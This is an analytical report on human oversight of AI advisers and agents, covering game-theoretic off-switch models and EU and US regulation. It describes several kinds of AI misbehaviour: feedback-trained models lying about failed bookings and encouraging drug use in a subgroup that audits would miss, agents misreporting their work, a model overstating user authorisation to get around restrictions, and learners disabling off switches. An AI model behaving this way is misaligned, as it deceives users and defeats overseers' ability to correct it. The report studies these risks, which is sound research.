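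In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the model acted as a booking assistant for users who couldn't see that a booking had failed. It learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on whether the user should travel, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

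In the simulation, the assistant met all four tests of manipulation. Hiding the failure earned it better ratings, and it came to behave as if it were pursuing those ratings. The users couldn't see what it was doing, and they ended up without a ticket.

In another test, a chatbot discussed users' personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour, and their descriptions suggested that they were easily led. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who checked the conversations of 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

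Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them, whereas the same doctor may use an advisory system every day.

### Agents that ask for permission

Coding agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many ask the user to approve each action before they take it. Over time this leads people to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

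The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains that checking an agent is hard because users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans and results faster than they can review them. The agent may also misreport what a tool returned or give reasons that aren't the ones behind its actions, and its final report may conceal a failure.

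According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who use the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

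Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes. They may pay more attention when deciding what they want done than when deciding whether to run one command. But the plan itself may be misleading.

Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were also not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. The gap is still large. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 143. Only six of those 143 were commands the automated check had missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

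Careless approvals could do further damage if developers treat them as evidence that the agent did well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a potential feedback loop in which "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". Tired users approve confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. If those approvals become training data, the agent learns to produce more such summaries and plans, and the next users have even less to check.

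Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how little a developer could learn from such approvals. If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11%. After 50 requests, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, an approval lowers those odds by about 2%. This calculation combines data from real users and paid testers, so it is only an illustration.

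The paper presents the loop as a risk and gives no example of a system in which it has occurred. None of these studies and system cards reports a confirmed case of a deployed advisory system learning by itself to mislead someone responsible for safety.

The closest evidence of such manipulation comes from Anthropic's own use of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, the company's monitoring found that the model had worked around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task. There is no evidence that it learned to do this from people's approval. The lack of a confirmed case of manipulation is only weak reassurance, because operators who had been misled would be unlikely to report it.

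### Whether better ratings and honesty training solve the problem

The main reply to these concerns is that developers can improve the ratings and rewards. Wen and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. When they rewarded models for correct answers instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore a major cause of the problem.

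Newer models also do better on several measures of honesty. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported much less flattery and hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more replies that discouraged or lectured the user.

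These comparisons don't show which changes in training were responsible. The figures also depend heavily on the test. Sonnet 4.6 had a 65.2% rate of dishonest summaries, but a rate of only 0.46% in Anthropic's search for false reports during training.

Improving the raters may help less than improving the rewards. In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the reward models for the passages was trained on the judgments of people who rated similar arguments without a time limit. Training on that reward model still caused a 24-percentage-point increase in the share of wrong answers that readers approved.

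Adding safety training doesn't always work either. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model was less likely to detect.

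The case for better rewards is strongest where developers can find out what was true. For example, they can run a program the model wrote against many hidden tests and reward the model only if the program passes. But a doctor who rates a model's diagnosis on the day it is made may have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. A hospital could instead score the diagnosis against what later happened to the patient, but that would be slower, and the outcome would not always show whether the diagnosis was right.

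## Mathematical models of a human veto

Better rewards can reduce a system's incentive to mislead the people who check it. Researchers have also used game theory to work out when a system would best serve its own objective by leaving the decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the basic model.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to the person it works for. U can be positive or negative. The person knows it, but the robot has only a rough idea. The robot's objective is to get the best result for the person, and it has three choices:

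- act at once, which bypasses the person and yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it (U) or press the off switch (0).

A person who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so neither of the other two choices can do better. If the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average.

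Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and stopping yields 0. Waiting for a person who judges perfectly yields 6 on average, because the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and blocks it when it is worth −20.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is sure of U has nothing to learn from the person and no reason to wait if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about their objectives. The uncertainty has to be realistic, though, because too much of it makes a robot less useful.

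### When the person makes mistakes

Let q be the share of bad actions that the person blocks, and r the share of good actions that they wrongly block. In the example, waiting yields

6(1 − r) − 8(1 − q)

If the person never blocks a good action, this simplifies to 8q − 2, so the veto is better than stopping only if q exceeds 0.25. Wrongful blocks raise that threshold to 0.25 + 0.75r. If the person decides by tossing a coin, q and r are both 0.5, and waiting for them yields −1.

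Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands from its coding agent. At that rate, waiting would yield about −0.9 even if no good actions were blocked. In ordinary coding, bad commands are much rarer than bad actions are in this example, so acting at once may be better than stopping. If so, the veto helps only if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking good actions.

An adviser can lower q without tampering with the off switch. Suppose an operator blocks 90% of bad actions when they see a warning sign and 10% when they don't, and never blocks a good action. The table shows what happens if the adviser passes on only some of the signs.

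| Warning signs passed on | q | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.90 | 5.2 |
| Half | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| About 19% | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| None | 0.10 | −1.2 |

A robot that shares the operator's goal would pass every sign on to the operator, because that raises its own score. But a system that earns a point for each approved action would gain by hiding the signs, because the operator would approve 64% of its proposals when q is 0.9 and 96% when q is 0.1. The off-switch result therefore also requires the machine and the person to have the same goal, which they did not in the Practice Fusion case.

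In the off-switch game, the robot can disable the switch but can't change what the person sees. Some practical tests also fail to account for manipulation of the operator. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether coding agents obey a request to shut down, and acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In the example, a moderately error-prone person of this kind would block 88% of bad actions and 27% of good ones, and waiting would still yield about 3.4. They accept that some people are too unreliable to be given a veto, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch.

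The assumption that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise is doubtful for an operator who has been misled. The crew of Flight 447 did not recognise the stall even though their lives were at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error. It calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic.

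In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore concludes that whether a machine defers depends on its other sources of information as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty. Many advisory systems have such sources, including sensors and patient records.

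### When each side sees only part of the situation

Real operators rarely know exactly what an action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the person and the machine different pieces of the information. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

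| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing from the request. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the user blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user's answers stay the same, but the pair gains the +3 that the user would have blocked. The average rises to 1.75, the best possible without further communication. An assistant can therefore have a reason to bypass the veto even when it shares the user's goal and the user reasons perfectly.

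A person who knows everything relevant that the machine knows can always have the final say, and a machine with the same advantage over the person never needs to ask. In other cases, giving the person more information can make it better for the machine to ask less often. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant asks every time when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

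This happens because a request also carries information. If the assistant asks about only one type of code, the user can tell from the request which type it is. A user who sees the full version number can use this to block only the worst combination.

Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the assistant can tell the user exactly what it has seen, it loses nothing by always asking. In the first example, the user would then block both bad combinations, for an average of 2. But when communication is limited, Garber and colleagues show that allowing one extra message can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does.

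These results assume that both sides have the same goal, know the rules of the game and can ask and answer without spending time or effort. Few real operators meet these conditions. Flight 447's crew did not know how the flight director chose its targets, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action as AI agents carry out longer sequences of actions. If asking takes time or effort, even a well-designed assistant has a reason to ask less.

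*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game and specifies a small set of objectives that guarantee the machine will accept correction, instead of relying on a shared goal.

### When hiding information helps

Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores what a request implies. Giving this user more information can make the result worse, so a helpful assistant may have a reason to withhold some. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this problem in detail in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They say an assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the person less informed than another action with the same practical effects would.

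An assistant that shares its user's goal often has reason to be open. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without logs, the user should not run the experiment, and the payoff is 0. The best assistant turns logging on so that the user sees any failure, which raises the average payoff to 0.5. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues instead hid failures.

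Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which hiding information can help the person:

- The assistant knows something it can't easily explain. A user wants to install a version of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, but doesn't know which versions fit the other software. The assistant removes the incompatible ones from the list, so that any choice works.
- The assistant needs to learn what the user prefers. It makes one of two similar computers look like a different type and watches which one the user picks, so that it can choose correctly later.
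- The user finds the full information confusing. A short summary says which of two command options is better, while the manual also says by how much.

In the third case, the model assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The better option is worth either 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. With the manual, the user sometimes faces a close choice between 1 and 0, and gets 3.86 on average. With the summary, the choice is always between an expected 4 and 0, and the average is 3.93, so hiding the detail helps slightly.

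The second case is the most troubling for a veto, because the assistant shows the user something false. It does not need to do this if the user can state their preferences. Similarly, the assistant does not need to shorten the CUDA list if it can communicate clearly with the user, though Emmons and colleagues point out that explanations take time and people can misunderstand them.

In one simulation, a person chose among five products with an assistant's help. The person knew one part of each product's value, and the assistant knew the other part for two of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the person with no real choice. With a more reliable person, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. An assistant with no information of its own only made things worse by hiding products.

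Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs. A user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Without that knowledge, the user can't distinguish the list from one whose sponsor paid to remove its competitors. Doctors using Practice Fusion were just as uninformed about its alerts. The argument for helpful hiding therefore doesn't extend to systems whose owners keep the filtering rules or goals secret.

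### Which algorithms learn from overrides

The models so far describe the best possible behaviour, but a real system's behaviour depends on how it learns. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied systems that learn from rewards while a supervisor sometimes replaces their chosen actions.

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After each step, it adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the best next action, as if the system were certain to take that action. Overrides don't enter this calculation, so the system learns the same estimates it would have learned without a supervisor.

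Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action instead of the value of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the system would have chosen, so it also ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so situations in which a supervisor steps in look less rewarding and the system learns to avoid them. Evolution strategies, a fourth method, try variations of the system's whole behaviour and favour those that earn the most reward, including any that get around the supervisor.

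In one test, the system could do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it could do the task properly or cheat by exploiting a flaw for one extra point. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor checked what the system would do in the simulation and aborted the task if it would cheat there. The average rewards below follow from the test's rules. In a second test, the system could disable its off switch.

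| Method | Behaviour in the first test | Average reward | Disabled the off switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Tried to cheat in reality and got caught | −2.6 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chose the unsupervised simulation and cheated there | 0.6 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality | 2.7 | Yes |

Doing the real task would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider the two lowest-scoring methods arguably the best, because the supervisor can see from their failed attempts that the reward has a flaw. But a system that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself. In a third test, the same two methods led the system to drink whisky that made its later moves erratic.

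The protection works only if the override changes the action without changing how the system scores its proposal. This condition often won't hold for advisory systems. If a prescribing aid loses a point whenever a doctor refuses its suggestion, the refusal is part of the reward, and even a Q-learning system will learn to avoid it. The mathematical guarantee also requires the system to try every action in every situation repeatedly, which isn't possible with real patients. Training language models on human ratings is probably closer to evolution strategies, since it favours whatever answers score well, but Langlois and Everitt did not test this kind of training.

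### When the machine knows about a danger

*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a series of decisions in which an AI either goes ahead or asks, and a person either trusts or oversees it. If their payoffs are aligned in a particular way, any extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the person. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) adds private information for both the AI and the person.

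In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30. The robot doesn't know how much the operator values safety over speed.

For this operator, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The average is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator would let the robot continue. The operator would step in only if the chance of a hazard were above about 0.34. Asking carries a 100-point penalty and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls.

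The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the request that the grab is worth −840, and stops it. Asking is worthwhile as long as the robot assigns at least a 12% probability to the operator being someone who would want to stop. Tong calls the cases that this shared understanding would fix a "slab" of avoidable harm.

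Over repeated rounds, the operator could also learn from accidents or from earlier requests. Either way, the robot may take at least one harmful action before the operator starts to intervene.

The credibility of the request therefore determines the result, and real requests often aren't credible. Most requests from Anthropic's coding agent, for example, are probably routine. Suppose only 5% of the robot's proposals are hazardous and it asks about all the hazardous ones. Under Tong's payoffs, an operator who reasons perfectly would stop acting on requests once the robot also asked about more than roughly 10% of the safe proposals.

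Tong's robot also can't cancel its own proposal, unlike the robot in the off-switch game. If it could, it might prevent some of this harm without asking anyone. The operator can intervene only when the robot asks, so the veto depends on the robot reporting the danger. Tong can assume it will because the robot and the operator share the same reward. If the owner gained from faster work, the robot could have a reason to stay silent, and an operator who had learned to rely on its requests would take its silence to mean the shelf was safe.

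## What laws and safety rules assume about the human check

The operator in Tong's warehouse could stop the robot but relied on it to report the danger. Safety rules for advisory systems have a similar weakness. Most protect the operator's power to refuse, but they set weaker requirements for what the system reports and rarely require tests of whether operators catch its errors.

| Rule | What the operator must be able to do | What the system must tell them | Required test that people catch errors | Status |
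| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Enough to understand its abilities and limits | None specified | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance | Take over at any time | When to pay attention, and when it detects its own limits | Authorities test the system, not how often drivers catch errors | In force since September 2024 |
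| US federal rules on driver assistance | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | None before sale | No dedicated standard |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | Review the basis of a recommendation | That basis | None before sale | Guidance revised in January 2026 |
| EU proposal on AI in aviation | Keep authority over decisions | Explanations suited to the task | Human-factors assessment | Proposed in November 2025 |

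### The EU duty to make oversight possible

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring, and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

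- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The last two abilities amount to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The first and third concern epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. The list doesn't cover fitting intentions.

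Making operators aware of automation bias is a modest goal, and warnings and training did not stop bad advice from misleading many of Lyell and colleagues' students and the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn users, for instance, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. The duty to make operators aware is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can check that a warning exists but not whether a tired operator was thinking of it.

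Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a test of whether people catch errors. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems, but they define the measures themselves, and most providers of stand-alone systems also assess their own compliance. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border work.

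Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) say in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that Article 14 takes too simple a view of human involvement. They describe a route planner that could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes, or plan the trip with the driver from the start. The driver has a veto in all three designs, but a driver who can only accept or reject a route has no influence on how the planner reaches it. Chiodo and colleagues expect people in such passive roles to be especially prone to automation bias and fatigue.

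Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without complying until its design changes significantly.

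The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already give protection equal to the Act's, and it can then limit duties under the Act, including those in Article 14.

### Why the ban on manipulation may miss a misleading adviser

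Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans certain manipulative systems outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
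3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The prescribing aid in the earlier example, which is rewarded for accepted suggestions, could learn to delete a sentence about side effects. This case would meet the first condition because a hospital uses the aid.

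The second condition is broader than its wording suggests. The guidelines cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, including through training on human feedback. They also count misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing to stop people noticing another. Even accurate information can mislead, according to the guidelines. But manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, and the provider could argue that the aid was simply learning to write shorter messages.

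For the third condition, regulators normally consider the average member of the group the system affects. A provider could argue that the average doctor knows the drug's side effects or can look them up, so a missing sentence does not appreciably impair the decision. The experiments with doctors are good evidence against this. The guidelines also cite a court ruling that allows for cognitive biases in the average consumer. Still, the provider can use doctors' training as a defence, which it could not do if the aid had misled patients directly.

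The fourth condition covers harm to patients, because the victim doesn't have to be the person whose decision the system distorted. Proving that the omission caused the harm is harder. If leaving out the sentence raised serious reactions from 20 to 25 in every 10,000 prescriptions, nobody could tell which five patients would otherwise have been safe. The guidelines accept harm that is reasonably likely and treat the number of victims as relevant, so statistical evidence might be enough. But a regulator would first have to suspect that something was missing, and would then need a comparison group.

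The guidelines say that regulators should interpret the ban narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But they also say that the ban may cover a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being evaluated, since such behaviour defeats outside oversight. A case over an advisory system is therefore possible, but a case over a chatbot that impersonates a relative to steal money would be much easier to bring.

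The ban does not cover some advisers. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes the Practice Fusion alert. Only a few articles of the amended Act apply to high-risk AI in cars and aircraft, and they do not include Article 5 or Article 14. The EU's laws on those products are supposed to incorporate equivalents of the high-risk requirements eventually.

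### Driving

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible, such as Tesla's FSD. It applies in the EU and other places that use UN vehicle approvals. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly strong warnings if they look away for more than a few seconds, and eventually stop the car if they don't respond. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do.

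The system must also alert the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits. This duty only partly covers the problem that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla cars, because the alleged defect is that the cars failed to detect poor visibility, and a system can't alert the driver to a limit it hasn't detected.

Approval authorities review the manufacturer's safety evidence and run track and road tests before sale, and manufacturers must report safety problems afterwards. These tests can show that a warning appears on time, but not how many ordinary drivers would respond correctly after an hour of uneventful driving. A separate EU rule requires carmakers to test drowsiness warnings on people, but the test measures whether the car recognises drowsiness, not what the driver does next.

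The United States has no federal standard for how driver assistance systems must monitor or warn the driver. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general safety standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla updated the software to make the alerts more prominent. Four months later, after more crashes in updated cars, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked.

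This approach has the advantage of judging a system by how real drivers use it. But the human check gets its first real test on public roads, and the regulator depends on crash reports, which can be incomplete.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

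The FDA's guidance, which the agency revised in January 2026, explains how to meet the last condition. Developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed in studies. The agency has treated software for urgent decisions as failing this condition, because the professional has no time to review the recommendation. The 2026 revision also relaxed the rules for software that shows the doctor a single recommendation with no alternatives to compare it with, provided only one option is clinically appropriate.

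The exemption requires that professionals be able to review the advice, but it doesn't require them to do so. Drug-interaction alerts are a standard example of exempt software, and most of the students in Lyell and colleagues' study failed to catch incorrect alerts even with a drug reference available. The condition also concerns the medical basis of a recommendation, so a doctor could review all of it without learning that a drug company had paid for the alert.

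Exempt software needs no FDA review before sale, so no regulator checks whether doctors catch its errors. Software that reads mammograms can't use the exemption, and the FDA often expects its makers to compare radiologists' accuracy with and without it. This comparison comes much closer to testing the human check. But accuracy can rise on average while falling on the cases the software gets wrong, and Taib and colleagues found such a fall among British screening readers.

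### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems improve what a person perceives (1A) or support their choices (1B). Level 2 systems carry out tasks alongside a person, either under that person's direction (2A) or collaborating more freely towards a shared goal (2B). Level 3 covers more advanced automation, with or without human supervision.

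The airport recommender in Zhang and colleagues' simulator would be a Level 1B system. The levels depend on who decides and acts, so they don't measure how strongly advice influences the decision. Even the version that only highlighted possible problems, without recommending an airport, shifted some pilots' choices.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI, which cover machine-learning systems at Levels 1 and 2. The proposal addresses how developers train and check these systems, what explanations users need, and how people and AI work together. EASA took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation.

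Older kinds of cockpit software, such as the flight director on Flight 447, come under ordinary aircraft certification. For large aircraft, EASA's design standard now requires that equipment behave predictably and that crews be able to detect and manage their own errors. Regulators added this requirement after certifying the A330. Manufacturers often demonstrate compliance with pilots in simulators. Of the rules compared here, this requirement comes closest to testing the human check, but it depends on manufacturers including the right failures in their tests. A simulator session with reliable speed readings would not have revealed the contradictory guidance on Flight 447.

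### False assumptions and the Spanish police audit

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a brief on human oversight called *TechDispatch #2/2025*. It lists assumptions that often turn out to be wrong, and several of them underlie the rules above.

One assumption is that systems will hand over control in unusual situations. The EDPS points out that a system may not recognise such a situation or may have no way to hand over control. Another assumption is that explanations improve oversight. In an experiment the brief describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. This is a problem for the FDA's exemption, which relies on clinicians to use the explanations they receive.

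The brief also questions whether operators really have authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help each unemployed person would get. Advisers could override it, but some managers discouraged or prohibited this. Employers can also affect operators' intentions. In a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants did not favour fair recommendations over unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

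The EDPS suggests that when users rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should assume the system is making the decisions and build their oversight around that. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The brief cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of further domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment is.

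The figure alone can't show that officers were rubber-stamping the scores, because it doesn't say how often the scores were wrong or which ones the officers rejected. In each of these invented examples, officers follow 950 of 1,000 scores:

| Situation | Wrong scores | Wrong scores rejected | Right scores rejected | Wrong scores followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers reject exactly the wrong scores | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
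| Officers reject only wrong scores but miss half | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Officers reject scores at random | 100 | 5 | 45 | 95 |

The check is perfect in the first case and useless in the third. Some agreement is also built in, because officers answer the questions that produce the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger may give answers that produce a high score and then agree with it.

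Officers accepted 95% of the scores, so if more than 5% were wrong, some errors must have got through. It is hard to find out whether that happened, because police protection changes the outcome. If a woman with a high score gets protection and suffers no further violence, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

Planted errors would provide better evidence. The EDPS describes how airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they caught them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent had a high approval rate, which could have meant that nearly all the requests were safe. Only the commands planted in Anthropic's test showed how often people miss dangerous ones. Police could test officers the same way with invented cases in training, without putting anyone at risk.

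### The case for oversight duties

Critics say oversight duties give false comfort. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law wrongly assumed oversight would work. It called for randomised trials of oversight as part of the approval of high-risk systems, and for keeping a system off the market if people could not prevent its biases.

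Others want to rely less on individual operators. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Ben Green under which an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review. This would suit harms that appear only across thousands of decisions, but it would be too slow to help with a single wrong recommendation, such as one that misses something a doctor knows about the patient.

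One argument for oversight duties is that people do sometimes catch errors. The Parliament Magazine article itself mentions child welfare workers in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Without a legal duty, a provider could also sell a system that nobody can override or understand well enough to question. Article 14 applies alongside requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so the operator is not treated as the only safeguard. The EDPS criticises poor oversight but regards good oversight as one of several necessary protections.

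Article 14 may also be more useful against a manipulative adviser than the ban on manipulation. It requires that people can oversee a system effectively, whether or not the system uses manipulative techniques or causes significant harm. A regulator could therefore act against the prescribing aid because it leaves doctors unable to monitor it properly, without showing that the omission injured anyone. The regulator would still need evidence that the oversight was ineffective, and the Act doesn't say how to measure this.

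Randomised trials would supply such evidence, but they cost money, and a result for one version of a system may not hold after an update. A cheaper rule could require providers to test trained operators with planted errors before sale and report how many of the errors they catch. The EDPS has called for standard measures of how well oversight works. The Omnibus gives the EU until December 2027 to prepare the technical standards for stand-alone systems, and those standards could include such measures without any change to Article 14.

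## What the cases share and which safeguards fit them

Any standard measure of human oversight would have to work in very different settings. A driver has seconds to catch an error, while a doctor may have minutes, and some operators have far more independent evidence than others. The table compares the main cases, experiments and models.

| Case | Who benefits from the steering | Origin | What the operator could see independently | Time to decide | Did the veto work? |
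| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla's drowsiness prompt | Tesla, and possibly the driver | Designed | The road and their own tiredness | Seconds to minutes | Unknown |
| Tesla's missing visibility warnings | Nobody directly | Alleged fault | The road, but not what the cameras could see | Seconds | Not in the nine crashes |
| Practice Fusion's opioid alert | Purdue and Practice Fusion | Designed | The patient and the CDC guideline, but not the sponsor | Minutes | Not reliably |
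| Flight 447 | Nobody | Sensor fault made worse by design | Altitude and nose position, but no reliable speed | Under two minutes | No |
| Experiments with doctors and pilots | Nobody | Mostly errors planted by researchers | The scan, the patient's details or the flight data | Minutes | Sometimes |
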